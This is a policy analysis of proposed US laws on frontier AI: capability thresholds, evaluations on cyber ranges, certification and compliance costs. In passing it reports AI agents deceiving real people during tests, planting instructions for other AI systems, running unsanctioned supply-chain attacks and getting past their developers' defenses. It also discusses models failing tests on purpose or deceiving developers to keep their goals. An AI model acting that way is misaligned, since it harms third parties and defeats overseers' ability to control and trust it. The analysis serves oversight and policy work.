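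These are real advantages, assuming the courts let Congress make a duty depend on a future test result. But an automatic law can only apply rules that somebody has already thought of, and some of Skladany's examples show how hard it is to think of good ones in advance. One rule would make models deliberately give less than optimal answers as they become more powerful, to reduce the risk of a model pursuing a goal too single-mindedly. That might help, or it might only make their answers worse, including their medical advice. Legislators can amend such a law, as Skladany says, but in 2026 Congress has struggled to pass any AI law.

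Whether it is too early to write a commitment into law depends a good deal on what the commitment requires. It doesn't take a mature science of AI to know that an agent capable of breaking into servers should not have unmonitored internet access, or that somebody should be able to turn it off. These are ordinary security measures, and they would also help against dangers that nobody has yet predicted. If the threshold for requiring them is too low, some developers will take precautions a year early. A mistaken threshold for banning a model outright could deprive millions of people of a useful product, so there is a stronger case for leaving that decision to an official with a standby power.

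Congress could therefore write a few basic safeguards with a cautious threshold into the statute and leave the rest to the agency. The model clause could serve as a default that takes effect only if the Under Secretary does not issue minimum requirements for loss of control within the FRONTIER Act's 180 days. Developers that disliked the clause would then have a reason to help the agency finish on time.

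## Can capability thresholds be measured well enough to trigger legal duties?

An if-then law is only as good as the test that decides when it applies. If the threshold is too low, the law restricts harmless models, and if it is too high, dangerous ones run without safeguards. Congress could avoid testing capabilities by tying duties to the computing power used to train a model, to something the model has already done, or to the size of its developer. All three are easier to establish than a capability, but computing power and company size are weaker guides to how dangerous a model is, and duties that depend on what a model has already done come too late.

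### Four kinds of trigger

The big advantage of training compute is that a developer knows it before the model exists. But it measures what goes into a model, and the link between that and what the model can do has weakened. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note that no research identifies 10^26 operations as the point at which models become dangerous. Supporters of SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, meant the figure as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which gives better answers when given more computing power after training to think through a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at math and coding but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold.

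Counting the operations is also hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing power used to generate artificial training data or restart a failed training run, and how to treat a small model that a larger model designed. The FRONTIER Act settles one such question by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. It leaves most of the others open, and a developer close to the threshold could shift work into whatever the law doesn't count.

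A trigger based on observed behavior, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, avoids disputes about whether a model can do something, because the model has already done it. But the duty starts late, and a developer can avoid it by monitoring less, as with incident reports.

Behavior can also depend heavily on the situation a model is in. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, learned this in 2026 when it compared two simulated networks using seven models and 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access to match what a capable human attacker would have, and some of them used it to try to deceive real people. CyberScoop reports that an agent also hid instructions in places where it thought other AI systems might find and follow them. AISI admitted that its design choices had partly enabled this, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute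 flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Configuration mistakes had led some agents to wrongly conclude that the task had no legitimate solution, but AISI said the behavior was still "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate."

It is unclear whether an incident like this should count against the model or the tester. The Kill Switch Act would exclude the incident because it happened during structured testing, even though the agents had approached people outside the test.

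Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base regulation on the company. (Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office.) They compare AI developers to banks, which the government regulates largely as institutions because a safe product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it is badly run. A drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory. Some dangers at an AI company have little to do with any one model. For example, an employee might sabotage the company's security systems, or a foreign government might steal a valuable training method. Dozens of small models working together might also be as dangerous as a single large one.

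One sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to do so in the current one. Spending changes more slowly than technology, and officials without technical training can understand it. The law would also have less need to define a "new model", since a company could report at regular intervals on everything it was training, storing or running.

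A company might try to split itself up to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could handle this, as they already do in banking and labor law, and the FRONTIER Act counts a developer's affiliates together. But the bill requires only large developers to write a framework, and a developer counts as large only if it meets both a revenue minimum and a spending minimum. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could therefore train a frontier model and have to give the government little more than incident reports.

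Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities will spread to companies too small to be covered. AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in 2025 and that the gap later narrowed, though it cautions that this may not hold for the most recent jumps in hacking ability. A spending trigger could cover the first company to build a dangerous model but miss another company that matches that model within a year.

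The paper's strongest argument against capability triggers is that a company regulated only once it finds a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for one. The paper also argues that nobody agrees on how to measure such abilities, least of all during training, when they may first appear. These are good reasons not to use capability to decide which companies to regulate, but weaker objections to a law that covers companies by their spending, makes all of them run the same tests and requires more safeguards for models that exceed a set capability level. Such a law needs the capability test because you can't tell from a company's spending when a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI was just as large when it trained GPT-5.6 Sol as when it trained GPT-6 Astra a few months later, but the two models differ enormously in their ability to break into computer systems.

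| Trigger | What it measures | How it fails | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train a model | Misses small, efficient models; later covers ordinary ones | Stop just below the line, or shift work to uncounted categories |
| Measured capability | What a model can do in a test | Depends on the test and the tester's effort | Test halfheartedly, or train the model to do badly |
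| Observed behavior | What a model has already done | Starts late and depends on monitoring | Watch less, or call the incident a test |
| Company size or spending | The developer's resources | Misses smaller companies and can't show when a model becomes dangerous | Split the company or reclassify its spending |

### From April to December

The best public evidence on whether such a test can work comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent has to carry out an attack from start to finish. They are relevant to loss of control because an agent that can break into a well-protected network may also be able to get past its own developer's defenses, as OpenAI's agents did.

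In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a cyber range that imitates a small, weakly defended company, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos finished 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos then finished 6 of 10 attempts and also solved Cooling Tower, an industrial range that no earlier model had solved.

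AISI had meanwhile been building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network that follows many of the usual cyber defense recommendations. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no weakness deliberately planted for the model to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months on Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

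AISI announced on December 1, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that both models had solved the Zero Energy range the first time it tested them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, while its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429. Both models built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

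| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

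Small samples like these identify extreme success rates much better than intermediate ones. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, using the usual 95% confidence interval, so the improvement from 3 to 6 could be luck. Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a true rate of at least about 74%. If Congress set a threshold at 40%, for example, ten attempts would often give the wrong answer about whether a model had crossed it.

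A threshold of one success in 20 attempts, the standard in the model clause for containment, has a different weakness, which is that it can miss models that seldom succeed. It catches a model with a 10% success rate 88% of the time, but one with a 1% rate only 18% of the time. A 1% rate isn't negligible if a developer runs its agents thousands of times. Testing every 60 days helps, because six rounds would catch the model with the 1% rate about 70% of the time. The laxer standard of ten successes in 20 attempts would miss a model that breaks in a third of the time in nine out of ten tests.

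### Why a test can read too low

A failed test may only show that the testers didn't try hard enough. AISI let Mythos use up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) in each attempt on The Last Ones. The model was still making progress when it reached that limit, and AISI expects it would have done better with more. A developer that wanted a low score could set a smaller limit, give the model poor tools or stop after a few tries. Drawing out the most a model can do is called elicitation. A law that names a test but not a minimum level of elicitation leaves the developer to decide how hard to try.

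A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. The April version of Mythos did not complete Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first. AISI rightly declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

The most worrying possibility for loss of control is that a model recognizes it is being tested. It may then behave better than usual, or fail on purpose if success would lead to restrictions. OpenAI's agents were already reasoning about how ExploitGym's grader would judge them, although they were trying to score well. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite early experiments suggesting that models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals trained away, but add that it's disputed how well these experiments predict behavior outside the laboratory.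 Giving a model more attempts doesn't fix this problem, because it can fail deliberately every time. Testers can make a test look more like ordinary work and read the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, but neither method is certain to work.

### Why a test can read too high

Other features of a test make a model look more dangerous than it is. The Last Ones had no security staff trying to stop the attack, and a model lost nothing by setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network. Zero Energy was better protected, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that it had no security team either, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed an intruder during a 15-hour attack. (Hugging Face's attackers, however, had several days.)

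AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. With the safeguards on, Astra refuses 91.5% of the disguised hacking requests in one of OpenAI's tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A test without safeguards therefore overstates the danger of misuse by the public, but it is more realistic for loss of control inside a company, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

Finally, a model may do well on an old test because the answers have had time to spread. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze, reports that Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench test. It scored 39% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on another test, ExploitGym. A law that restricted models scoring above 50% would have applied to Astra under the first test but not the other two.

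Even the difficulty levels within a test can be unreliable. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware with no known weaknesses. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones. A threshold defined as "solves most medium challenges" might therefore not mean what legislators thought it did. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite", so the test still has some room to measure stronger models.

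Tests that trigger basic safeguards can accept some false alarms, because a mistaken containment duty does far less harm than a mistaken ban. These tests can give the model plenty of computing power and no defenders to overcome. A decision to withdraw a popular product needs a more realistic test.

None of these hacking tests directly measures loss of control, which also depends on whether the developer can stop the model. Two companies running identical models could face very different risks if only one watches its agents closely. A fuller test would run the model against the developer's actual containment and monitoring. That would be harder to standardize than a cyber range, so the simpler test is probably the better trigger, and the fuller one is better suited to checking the safeguards afterwards.

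### Could the rules keep up?

Suppose that an American agency had noticed Mythos in April 2026 and decided to change a legal threshold in response. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline for the first framework rules is a reasonable guide to how long Congress thinks a rule should take. The Act also makes changes to its coverage thresholds wait at least another 180 days after the final rule. If the clock had started on April 7, when Anthropic announced Mythos, it would have run like this:

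- **April 7, 2026:** The agency starts work on the rule.
- **October 4:** The agency publishes the final rule. AISI has already published tests of GPT-6 Astra.
- **November 10–13:** AISI tests GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and the model wins every time.
- **December 1:** AISI announces the results, 238 days after the start.
- **April 2, 2027:** The rule takes effect, 360 days after the start.

The rule would arrive four months after the announcement that models had beaten AISI's hardest network, and the agency would have written it with a model in mind that could beat the weak one less than a third of the time. Even this schedule is optimistic, because it assumes that the agency starts work on the first day and finishes within 180 days. Commerce did not come close to doing that with its earlier reporting rule.

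However, one of the two 180-day periods is a delay that applies only to the numbers that decide which models and developers the Act covers. Minimum requirements for frameworks, where a capability threshold would probably go, have no such delay. The Under Secretary must review them at least once a year and may update them at any time. An agency could therefore respond to a new AI capability in perhaps half the time by updating these requirements.

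AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy and four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra on it. All 12 runs together cost about $2,000 at the median price. The slow parts are building a good test and getting it through a rulemaking. Congress could therefore put the ability itself in the statute, for example "able to break into a well-defended network without human help", and let the agency replace the test at short notice. Developers would be less certain about exactly what the law required, but a precise threshold isn't much use to them either if it refers to an obsolete test.

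Tests become obsolete quickly. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) cites a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that evaluations meant to be hard for years "are saturated in months". David Slater, a founder of the security company Armadin, said his agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks.

Saturation is less of a problem for a legal trigger than for a researcher. A test that all the best models pass can't help a researcher compare them, but it can still show that a model has crossed the legal threshold. If every new model can finish The Last Ones, every new model needs the safeguards Congress attached to that ability. Saturation becomes a legal problem when the law has several levels and nobody has built a test for the next one.

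### Thresholds that only go up

The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its coverage thresholds but not lower them. The worry behind this rule is sensible, because computing gets cheaper and a threshold fixed at 10^26 operations will eventually cover university projects and small companies. Those companies also know that an ambitious official can't extend the law to them by lowering the thresholds.

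The Under Secretary could raise thresholds but not lower them, which doesn't fit well with the rest of the section. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level best calculated to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms would often call for a lower threshold, but the review required every two years covers only whether an increase is warranted.

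The 180-day delay is harmless as long as thresholds can only rise, since it only keeps some developers covered for longer. If Congress allowed reductions without changing the delay, a developer that the agency had identified as dangerous would have at least 180 days before any duty applied. A better rule would let the Under Secretary lower a threshold after a written finding, based on test results, that models below it have a specified capability. Newly covered developers could have 30 days to start reporting incidents and longer to write a framework.

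After 2026, yearly updates like those in the AI Kill Switch Act look slow for a capability test. Congress could instead make each official test expire after six months unless the agency confirmed that it still worked. The old test would stay in force until a replacement was ready. The agency would then have to review each test twice a year, and developers would know when to expect changes.

The FRONTIER Act's provisions on outside assessors already contain a version of this idea. An organization that wants a license must explain how its benchmarks will keep pace with the technology, and the Under Secretary must revoke the license if the organization's methods become obsolete. Assessors would be under more pressure to update their tests than the government would be to update its thresholds.

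### Who should certify that a model has crossed the line?

The developer is the obvious candidate to measure whether a model has crossed a threshold, since it can test during training, before outsiders have access. But it may miss things it would prefer not to find. OpenAI did rate GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the highest level on its own scale, and AISI's results supported the rating. However, OpenAI still released the model, and a company might be less open about its results if a high rating prevented release.

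Developers and outsiders can also reach different conclusions about the same model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. In late September, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out more unsanctioned supply-chain attacks than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks corrupt software that other people will install. Both findings could be right, because the two organizations used different simulations. But if only the developer can certify a result, AISI's finding would have no legal effect.

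A licensed private assessor would have reasons to be both lenient and strict. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose their own assessors, so assessors might learn that companies prefer lenient ones. But an assessor could lose its license if a model it verified turned out not to be adequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. It would face no similar penalty for raising a false alarm. Whether assessors end up lenient or strict probably depends on how often the Under Secretary revokes licenses.

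A government laboratory may lean toward false alarms, because it has no customers and officials usually get more blame for a disaster than for a delay. Political pressure could push it the other way, as CAISI's troubles suggest. A government test can also come too late. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra but published the results about two weeks after the launch. A legal certificate would have to be due before release or, for loss-of-control risks, before internal use. If the test is part of the classified process that the June executive order set up, a developer might also struggle to find out why its model failed.

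Using two certifiers makes it possible to choose which kind of mistake to risk. Suppose that a developer and a government laboratory each miss 20% of dangerous models and each raise a false alarm over 10% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, the results would be:

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models restricted |
|---|---|---|
| One certifier decides alone | 20% | 10% |
| Either can trigger the duty | 4% | 19% |
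| Both must agree | 36% | 1% |

The numbers are invented, and real errors would not be fully independent, since a model that hides an ability from one tester may well hide it from the other. But the pattern should hold. Letting either certifier trigger the duty therefore suits containment, while requiring both to agree suits a long ban, provided the basic precautions are in place until they do.

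## What would each option cost developers and innovation?

When a test wrongly flags a safe model, its developer pays for the mistake. Developers also pay when a rule works exactly as intended. There are five kinds of cost:

- paperwork, meaning the hours employees spend on reports and forms;
- staff and audits, including the engineers who run tests and build safeguards;
- delay, meaning the sales and research a company loses while it holds a model back;
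- disclosure of secrets, which can help a competitor, a spy or a plaintiff;
- uncertainty about future rules, which can put off investors and customers before any rule changes.

| Cost | Reporting-only office | Standby power | If-then law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | The main cost | Almost none until an order | Frameworks and test results |
| Staff and audits | A few people | Working shutdown controls, if the law requires them | The main cost |
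| Delay | None | None until an order, then possibly most of the business | Only if safeguards are late |
| Disclosure of secrets | Details of incidents | Evidence for a hearing | Security methods and test results |
| Uncertainty | Which incidents count | Whether officials will use the power, and how | Where the threshold will move |

None of the three options makes developers ask permission before every release, which is the main reason they would burden developers less than an approval system. The FRONTIER Act, for example, requires a public report on each new model, but the developer can publish the report on the day of release.

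### The price of a report

The Commerce Department proposed quarterly AI reports in 2024, but the proposal never took effect. In its Federal Register notice (2024), the department estimated that reporting would take all new respondents combined 5,000 hours a year. It thought that between zero and 15 companies were above its thresholds. If there were 15, each would have spent about 333 hours a year, or two months of one person's time. At $300 an hour, the whole industry would have spent $1.5 million a year.

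This estimate is probably too low. Commerce gave a single total and did not explain how it calculated the figure. A company would have had to notify the department of its activities and plans every quarter, answer follow-up questions within 30 days, fix an incomplete answer within 14 and clarify anything else within seven. Lawyers could easily spend 333 hours reviewing the safety tests of one model. But even if the true figure were ten times as high, the industry would have paid only $15 million a year.

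Some critics worried more about who would have to report than about how many hours it would take. Omaar (2024) warned in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that the rule "could burden open-source projects, hindering innovation". That was unlikely at first, since Commerce believed virtually no model then in use exceeded its threshold of 10^26 operations, but it becomes more likely as computing gets cheaper.

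Federal cyber-incident reporting provides a second cost estimate, for a far larger group. A 2022 law, CIRCIA, requires CISA to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cost about $2.6 billion over 11 years, according to the Congressional Research Service report *CIRCIA* (Jaikaran, 2024). Companies would pay about $1.4 billion of this, spread over 316,000 organizations (Jenner & Block, *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*), or roughly $400 a year each. CISA expected more than 200,000 reports (King & Spalding, *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents*, 2024), so companies would pay at most $7,000 per report on average.

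The government would pay the remaining $1.2 billion or so to receive and interpret the reports. Its share might be even larger for an AI reporting office, because there are few developers and their reports would be hard to interpret.

A report on a misbehaving frontier model would surely cost more than $7,000. If it cost $100,000, then 100 reports a year would cost the industry $10 million, and 2,000 would cost $200 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, the number of reports depends largely on the undefined term "loss of control". *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post about the bill, reads the term as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. If the Under Secretary agreed, developers might file constantly.

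Companies already subject to cybersecurity rules often complain about duplication. *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (Geller, 2026) describes how representatives of three critical infrastructure sectors listed conflicting and redundant rules that made their jobs much harder. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that many comments on the CIRCIA proposal asked for a narrower scope, less burden and closer alignment with other federal rules.

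Congress could easily repeat this problem with AI. If it passed all three House bills that require incident reports, a developer could have to report the same escape to the Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, again to the Commerce Secretary within seven days and again to Homeland Security within 15 days. Letting one report satisfy all three laws would cost the government almost nothing.

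### Who would pay for frameworks and audits?

An if-then law is more expensive than a reporting law because developers must test models, build safeguards and often hire auditors. The Commerce and CISA figures don't cover this work, so they can't be used as estimates of the cost of complying with SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's Code of Practice. There probably isn't an official figure for the FRONTIER Act yet either, because the Congressional Budget Office normally estimates what a bill would cost companies only after a full committee approves it.

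The bills do show who would pay.

| Group | Who is in it | Main standing duties |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, every frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A report on each new model; incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | The above, plus a framework, a yearly audit, quarterly risk summaries, registration and a fee |
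| FRONTIER Act, very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | The above, plus licensed outside assessments at least every six months |
| AI Kill Switch Act | At least $500 million in revenue in the previous year from a model that took more than $100 million of computing power | Working shutdown controls; incident reports within 15 days |

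Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in the announcement from Jay Obernolte's office that the act targets a handful of companies, "not the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem". He is mostly right. A startup that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor. A small company that crosses the computing threshold would have to publish reports on its models, but these would mostly need to cover things like intended uses, supported languages and the results of any risk assessments.

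The sponsors had already made the bill cheaper for medium-sized developers. Their June draft would have required any frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to use licensed assessors. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a tech industry group, expressed concern about the audit requirements, according to a Roll Call story republished by ArcaMax. The July bill requires licensed assessors only for the very large tier. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that likes the bill, notes that a large developer below that tier can use an unlicensed auditor with basic competence.

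For the very large companies, the outside assessments are probably the biggest ongoing cost. After each one, the developer has 14 days to tell the assessor what it will fix, the assessor has seven days to say whether that is enough, and the developer must report to the Under Secretary by day 30. A company that grows into this tier may have only 90 days to hire an assessor, and the government must license some assessors first.

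The extra cost of a framework should be much lower. Large developers already need one under SB 53, and those that signed the EU's code need one under that too. If Congress used similar wording, most of them could revise an existing document. Both the new expense and the safety benefit would come from minimum requirements that go further than what a company already does.

The AI Kill Switch Act should cost little for a developer that runs its model on its own servers, since it can already turn the model off. But the bill also covers companies that operate systems containing someone else's model. A software company earning $500 million a year from a coding assistant could therefore need its own shutdown controls even if it had never trained a frontier model. Non-commercial and academic services are exempt, and a company that corrects a trivial violation within 30 days has not broken the law.

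### Who gets to see the secrets?

The cost of disclosure is harder to estimate than the cost of an auditor's time. In 2024 Commerce acknowledged that the information it wanted was "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it. That information included the measures each company used to protect its model weights, its most valuable asset. A spy who stole the whole collection would learn how every leading American developer protects its weights.

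The FRONTIER Act lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Auditors also get full access, although a developer can make them read documents on its premises and restrict their note-taking. These precautions are sensible, but the bill has weaker protections for incident reports and the quarterly summaries of risks from internal models, since any state attorney general can opt in to receive them. In the worst case, fifty more offices would hold descriptions of what had gone wrong inside the companies. The bill also exempts the outside assessments from freedom-of-information requests but not the incident reports, which only the general exemption for trade secrets could protect.

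A reporting office could reduce the risk by collecting less information. If a model escaped through a package server, the office would need to know that, but it would rarely need the source code.

### Illustration 1: what would a $200 million program have to prevent?

Suppose the government and developers together spend $200 million a year on one of these options. That would pay for 400 specialists at $500,000 each. It is also close to what CISA expected its entire cyber-reporting rule to cost per year across 316,000 organizations, so it is a generous estimate for a few AI companies.

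The program breaks even when the yearly probability that it averts a disaster, multiplied by the loss from that disaster, equals its cost. For comparison, the table includes a small reporting office that costs $21.5 million. That figure combines the $20 million budget that the AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI with $1.5 million for the developers' 5,000 hours.

| Yearly cost | Break-even probability, $1 billion loss | Break-even probability, $100 billion loss |
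|---|---|---|
| $21.5 million | 2.15%, or once in 47 years | 0.02%, or once in 4,650 years |
| $200 million | 20%, or once in 5 years | 0.2%, or once in 500 years |

These are the probabilities that the program *averts* a disaster, which is less likely than the disaster itself. If the $200 million program stopped one disaster in four, it would need an 80% yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster to break even, or a 0.8% yearly chance of a $100 billion one.

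The larger program is therefore hard to justify on financial grounds if $1 billion is about the most that could be lost. Counting deaths strengthens the case somewhat. Federal agencies commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so 50 deaths would add at least $500 million. But the case for spending $200 million a year rests mainly on the possibility of much larger losses. Jaikaran cites an estimate that cybercrime would cost the United States more than $450 billion in 2024, and hacking by AI agents that nobody controls could plausibly add a good deal to that.

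The table makes the small office look like a better bargain than it is. The office can't restrict a model, so it can avert a disaster only if a developer or another agency acts on its findings. It may be far less likely to avert one than a program that can restrict models.

### Illustration 2: what would a mistaken suspension cost?

If the Commerce Secretary wrongly suspended the models of a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the company could lose at most about $6.2 billion in revenue during a 45-day provisional order ($50 billion × 45/365).

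The company would probably lose less, because an order against one new model would leave older ones running, and many customers would switch to those. If a fifth of the company's revenue depended on the suspended model, the loss would be $1.2 billion. The company would also save on computing. But some customers might never return, and a final order could add another 90 days, bringing the maximum loss to $18.5 billion.

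The country's loss from a suspension differs from the suspended company's. If a customer switches to a competitor, the company loses a sale but the economy loses very little. A hospital that can't switch quickly could lose far more than it was paying for the model.

A standby power costs developers almost nothing in a year when nobody uses it, so most of its cost comes from wrongful use. If officials made one mistake of this size every 20 years, the cost would average about $310 million a year, more than the whole program in the first illustration. One mistake per century would average $62 million a year. A justified order would cost the company just as much but might prevent something worse.

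If no lives were at stake, a complete shutdown in response to the smallest disaster that qualifies under the bills would often do more economic harm than the disaster. The FRONTIER Act treats $1 billion in property damage as catastrophic, but suspending a very large developer's models could cost six times that. Under the Kill Switch Act, $100 million in economic damage is enough to trigger an order with no expiry date.

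Both bills allow milder orders, and officials should usually start with those. Blocking one dangerous use or cutting a model's internet access might remove most of the risk while letting the developer keep most of its revenue.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act provides no compensation for a developer that the Secretary suspends by mistake. Paying compensation would move the cost to taxpayers and give officials a reason to check their evidence. But it might make the Secretary hesitate in a real emergency, so capping the payment might be a reasonable compromise.

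### The case against even small duties

These figures apply only if the duties stay as small as they are in the bills, which critics of regulation have good reason to doubt. For example, after Congress passed CIRCIA, a law about critical infrastructure, CISA proposed to apply it to 316,000 organizations. Jenner & Block describes the proposal as a significant expansion of federal reporting duties that does nothing to harmonize them with existing ones.

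There are signs that AI rules could grow in the same way. Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called it "only the first step" and said "more action needs to be taken". Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would rewrite the definitions of covered companies and models every year, and Moran's reporting bill leaves its thresholds entirely to the Commerce Secretary. Supporters of a scheme may also want to enlarge it before it starts. In its 2024 *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, IAPS, an AI policy think tank, asked Commerce to add a voluntary channel for company staff and outsiders to the proposed scheme. The channel was a good idea, but it would have made the scheme bigger.

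The FRONTIER Act's registration rule may be the best example of a small duty that could grow. It would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless the developer filed a statement about its owners and contacts and paid a fee. Any developer that met these requirements could proceed, but a later Congress could turn registration into a license by adding a few conditions.

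So far, though, AI rules have shrunk at least as often as they have grown. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, New York cut the RAISE Act's fines by 90%, and Commerce's reporting proposal lapsed when the executive order behind it ended. The FRONTIER Act would let officials narrow its coverage but not widen it. Even CIRCIA has been slow to take effect. Mascellino reports that CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule, which was still awaiting White House approval in November 2026.

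Legislators probably add rules fastest after a disaster, whether or not a small law already exists. An existing office might limit any overreaction, because legislators could ask it what went wrong before writing the next bill.

Critics also argue that the possibility of a shutdown does damage even if no shutdown happens. A bank that builds its customer service on one model has to consider that officials might turn the model off. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that such a customer would need a backup system that could switch to another model at once. Companies that the bills never mention would therefore have to pay for two suppliers. Investors would have to price in the risk of an order that a court might not review for more than six weeks.

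It is hard to tell how much this would deter anyone. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a six-week delay in November, which suggests investors can tolerate a pause. But the company chose that delay itself, and investors might react differently to a government order. The Kill Switch Act should worry them more than the FRONTIER Act because its orders would have no end date, so nobody could calculate what one would cost.

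Foreign competition is the hardest of these objections to answer. Neither power could switch off a Chinese model that a customer has already downloaded. Nearly 200 American startups urged Washington not to ban Chinese open-weight models, according to TechRepublic. If a US model were suspended for 45 days, some of its customers would probably move to one that US officials couldn't suspend. The government would then have less control over the models people used.

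The risk that a developer will lose its lead is a good argument against frequent or careless shutdowns, but a weak one against reporting duties. A developer that spends billions of dollars on training won't lose its lead by filing a few reports. A single suspension is also short compared with the lead that frontier models have had over open-weight ones, though that lead has been shrinking.

### Compared with what?

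Developers may face shutdowns even without a standby power. The government had no such power in June 2026, but it still got two of Anthropic's models taken offline with an improvised export order. In an announcement from his office, Rep. Ted Lieu said he wants the government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". His Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, said in the same announcement that "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should." Obernolte likewise promised developers "clear rules of the road".

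A known procedure can save money. A company that knows the grounds for an order can prepare evidence and build controls that would let officials restrict only one group of users. If the order states what the company must fix, engineers can start on that immediately. Customers can provide for a 45-day interruption in their contracts, and insurers can try to price it. A private letter whose legal basis nobody expected is much harder to plan for.

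The savings are easy to overstate, because officials could use a formal power more often than an improvised one. If a formal power halved the cost of each mistaken shutdown but tripled the number of mistakes, developers would be worse off. They would also be worse off if officials kept both powers, which the gap in the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause might allow. On balance, the argument for savings is fairly strong for the FRONTIER Act, which has time limits and conditions for lifting an order, but much weaker for the Kill Switch Act, which has neither.

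Groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Large developers still had something to gain from the draft, because a single federal standard could replace state duties. *Preemption is No Panacea*, by the lawyers Miller and Riddle (2026), summarizes the complaint from supporters of preemption that these duties are "numerous, expensive and potentially inconsistent."

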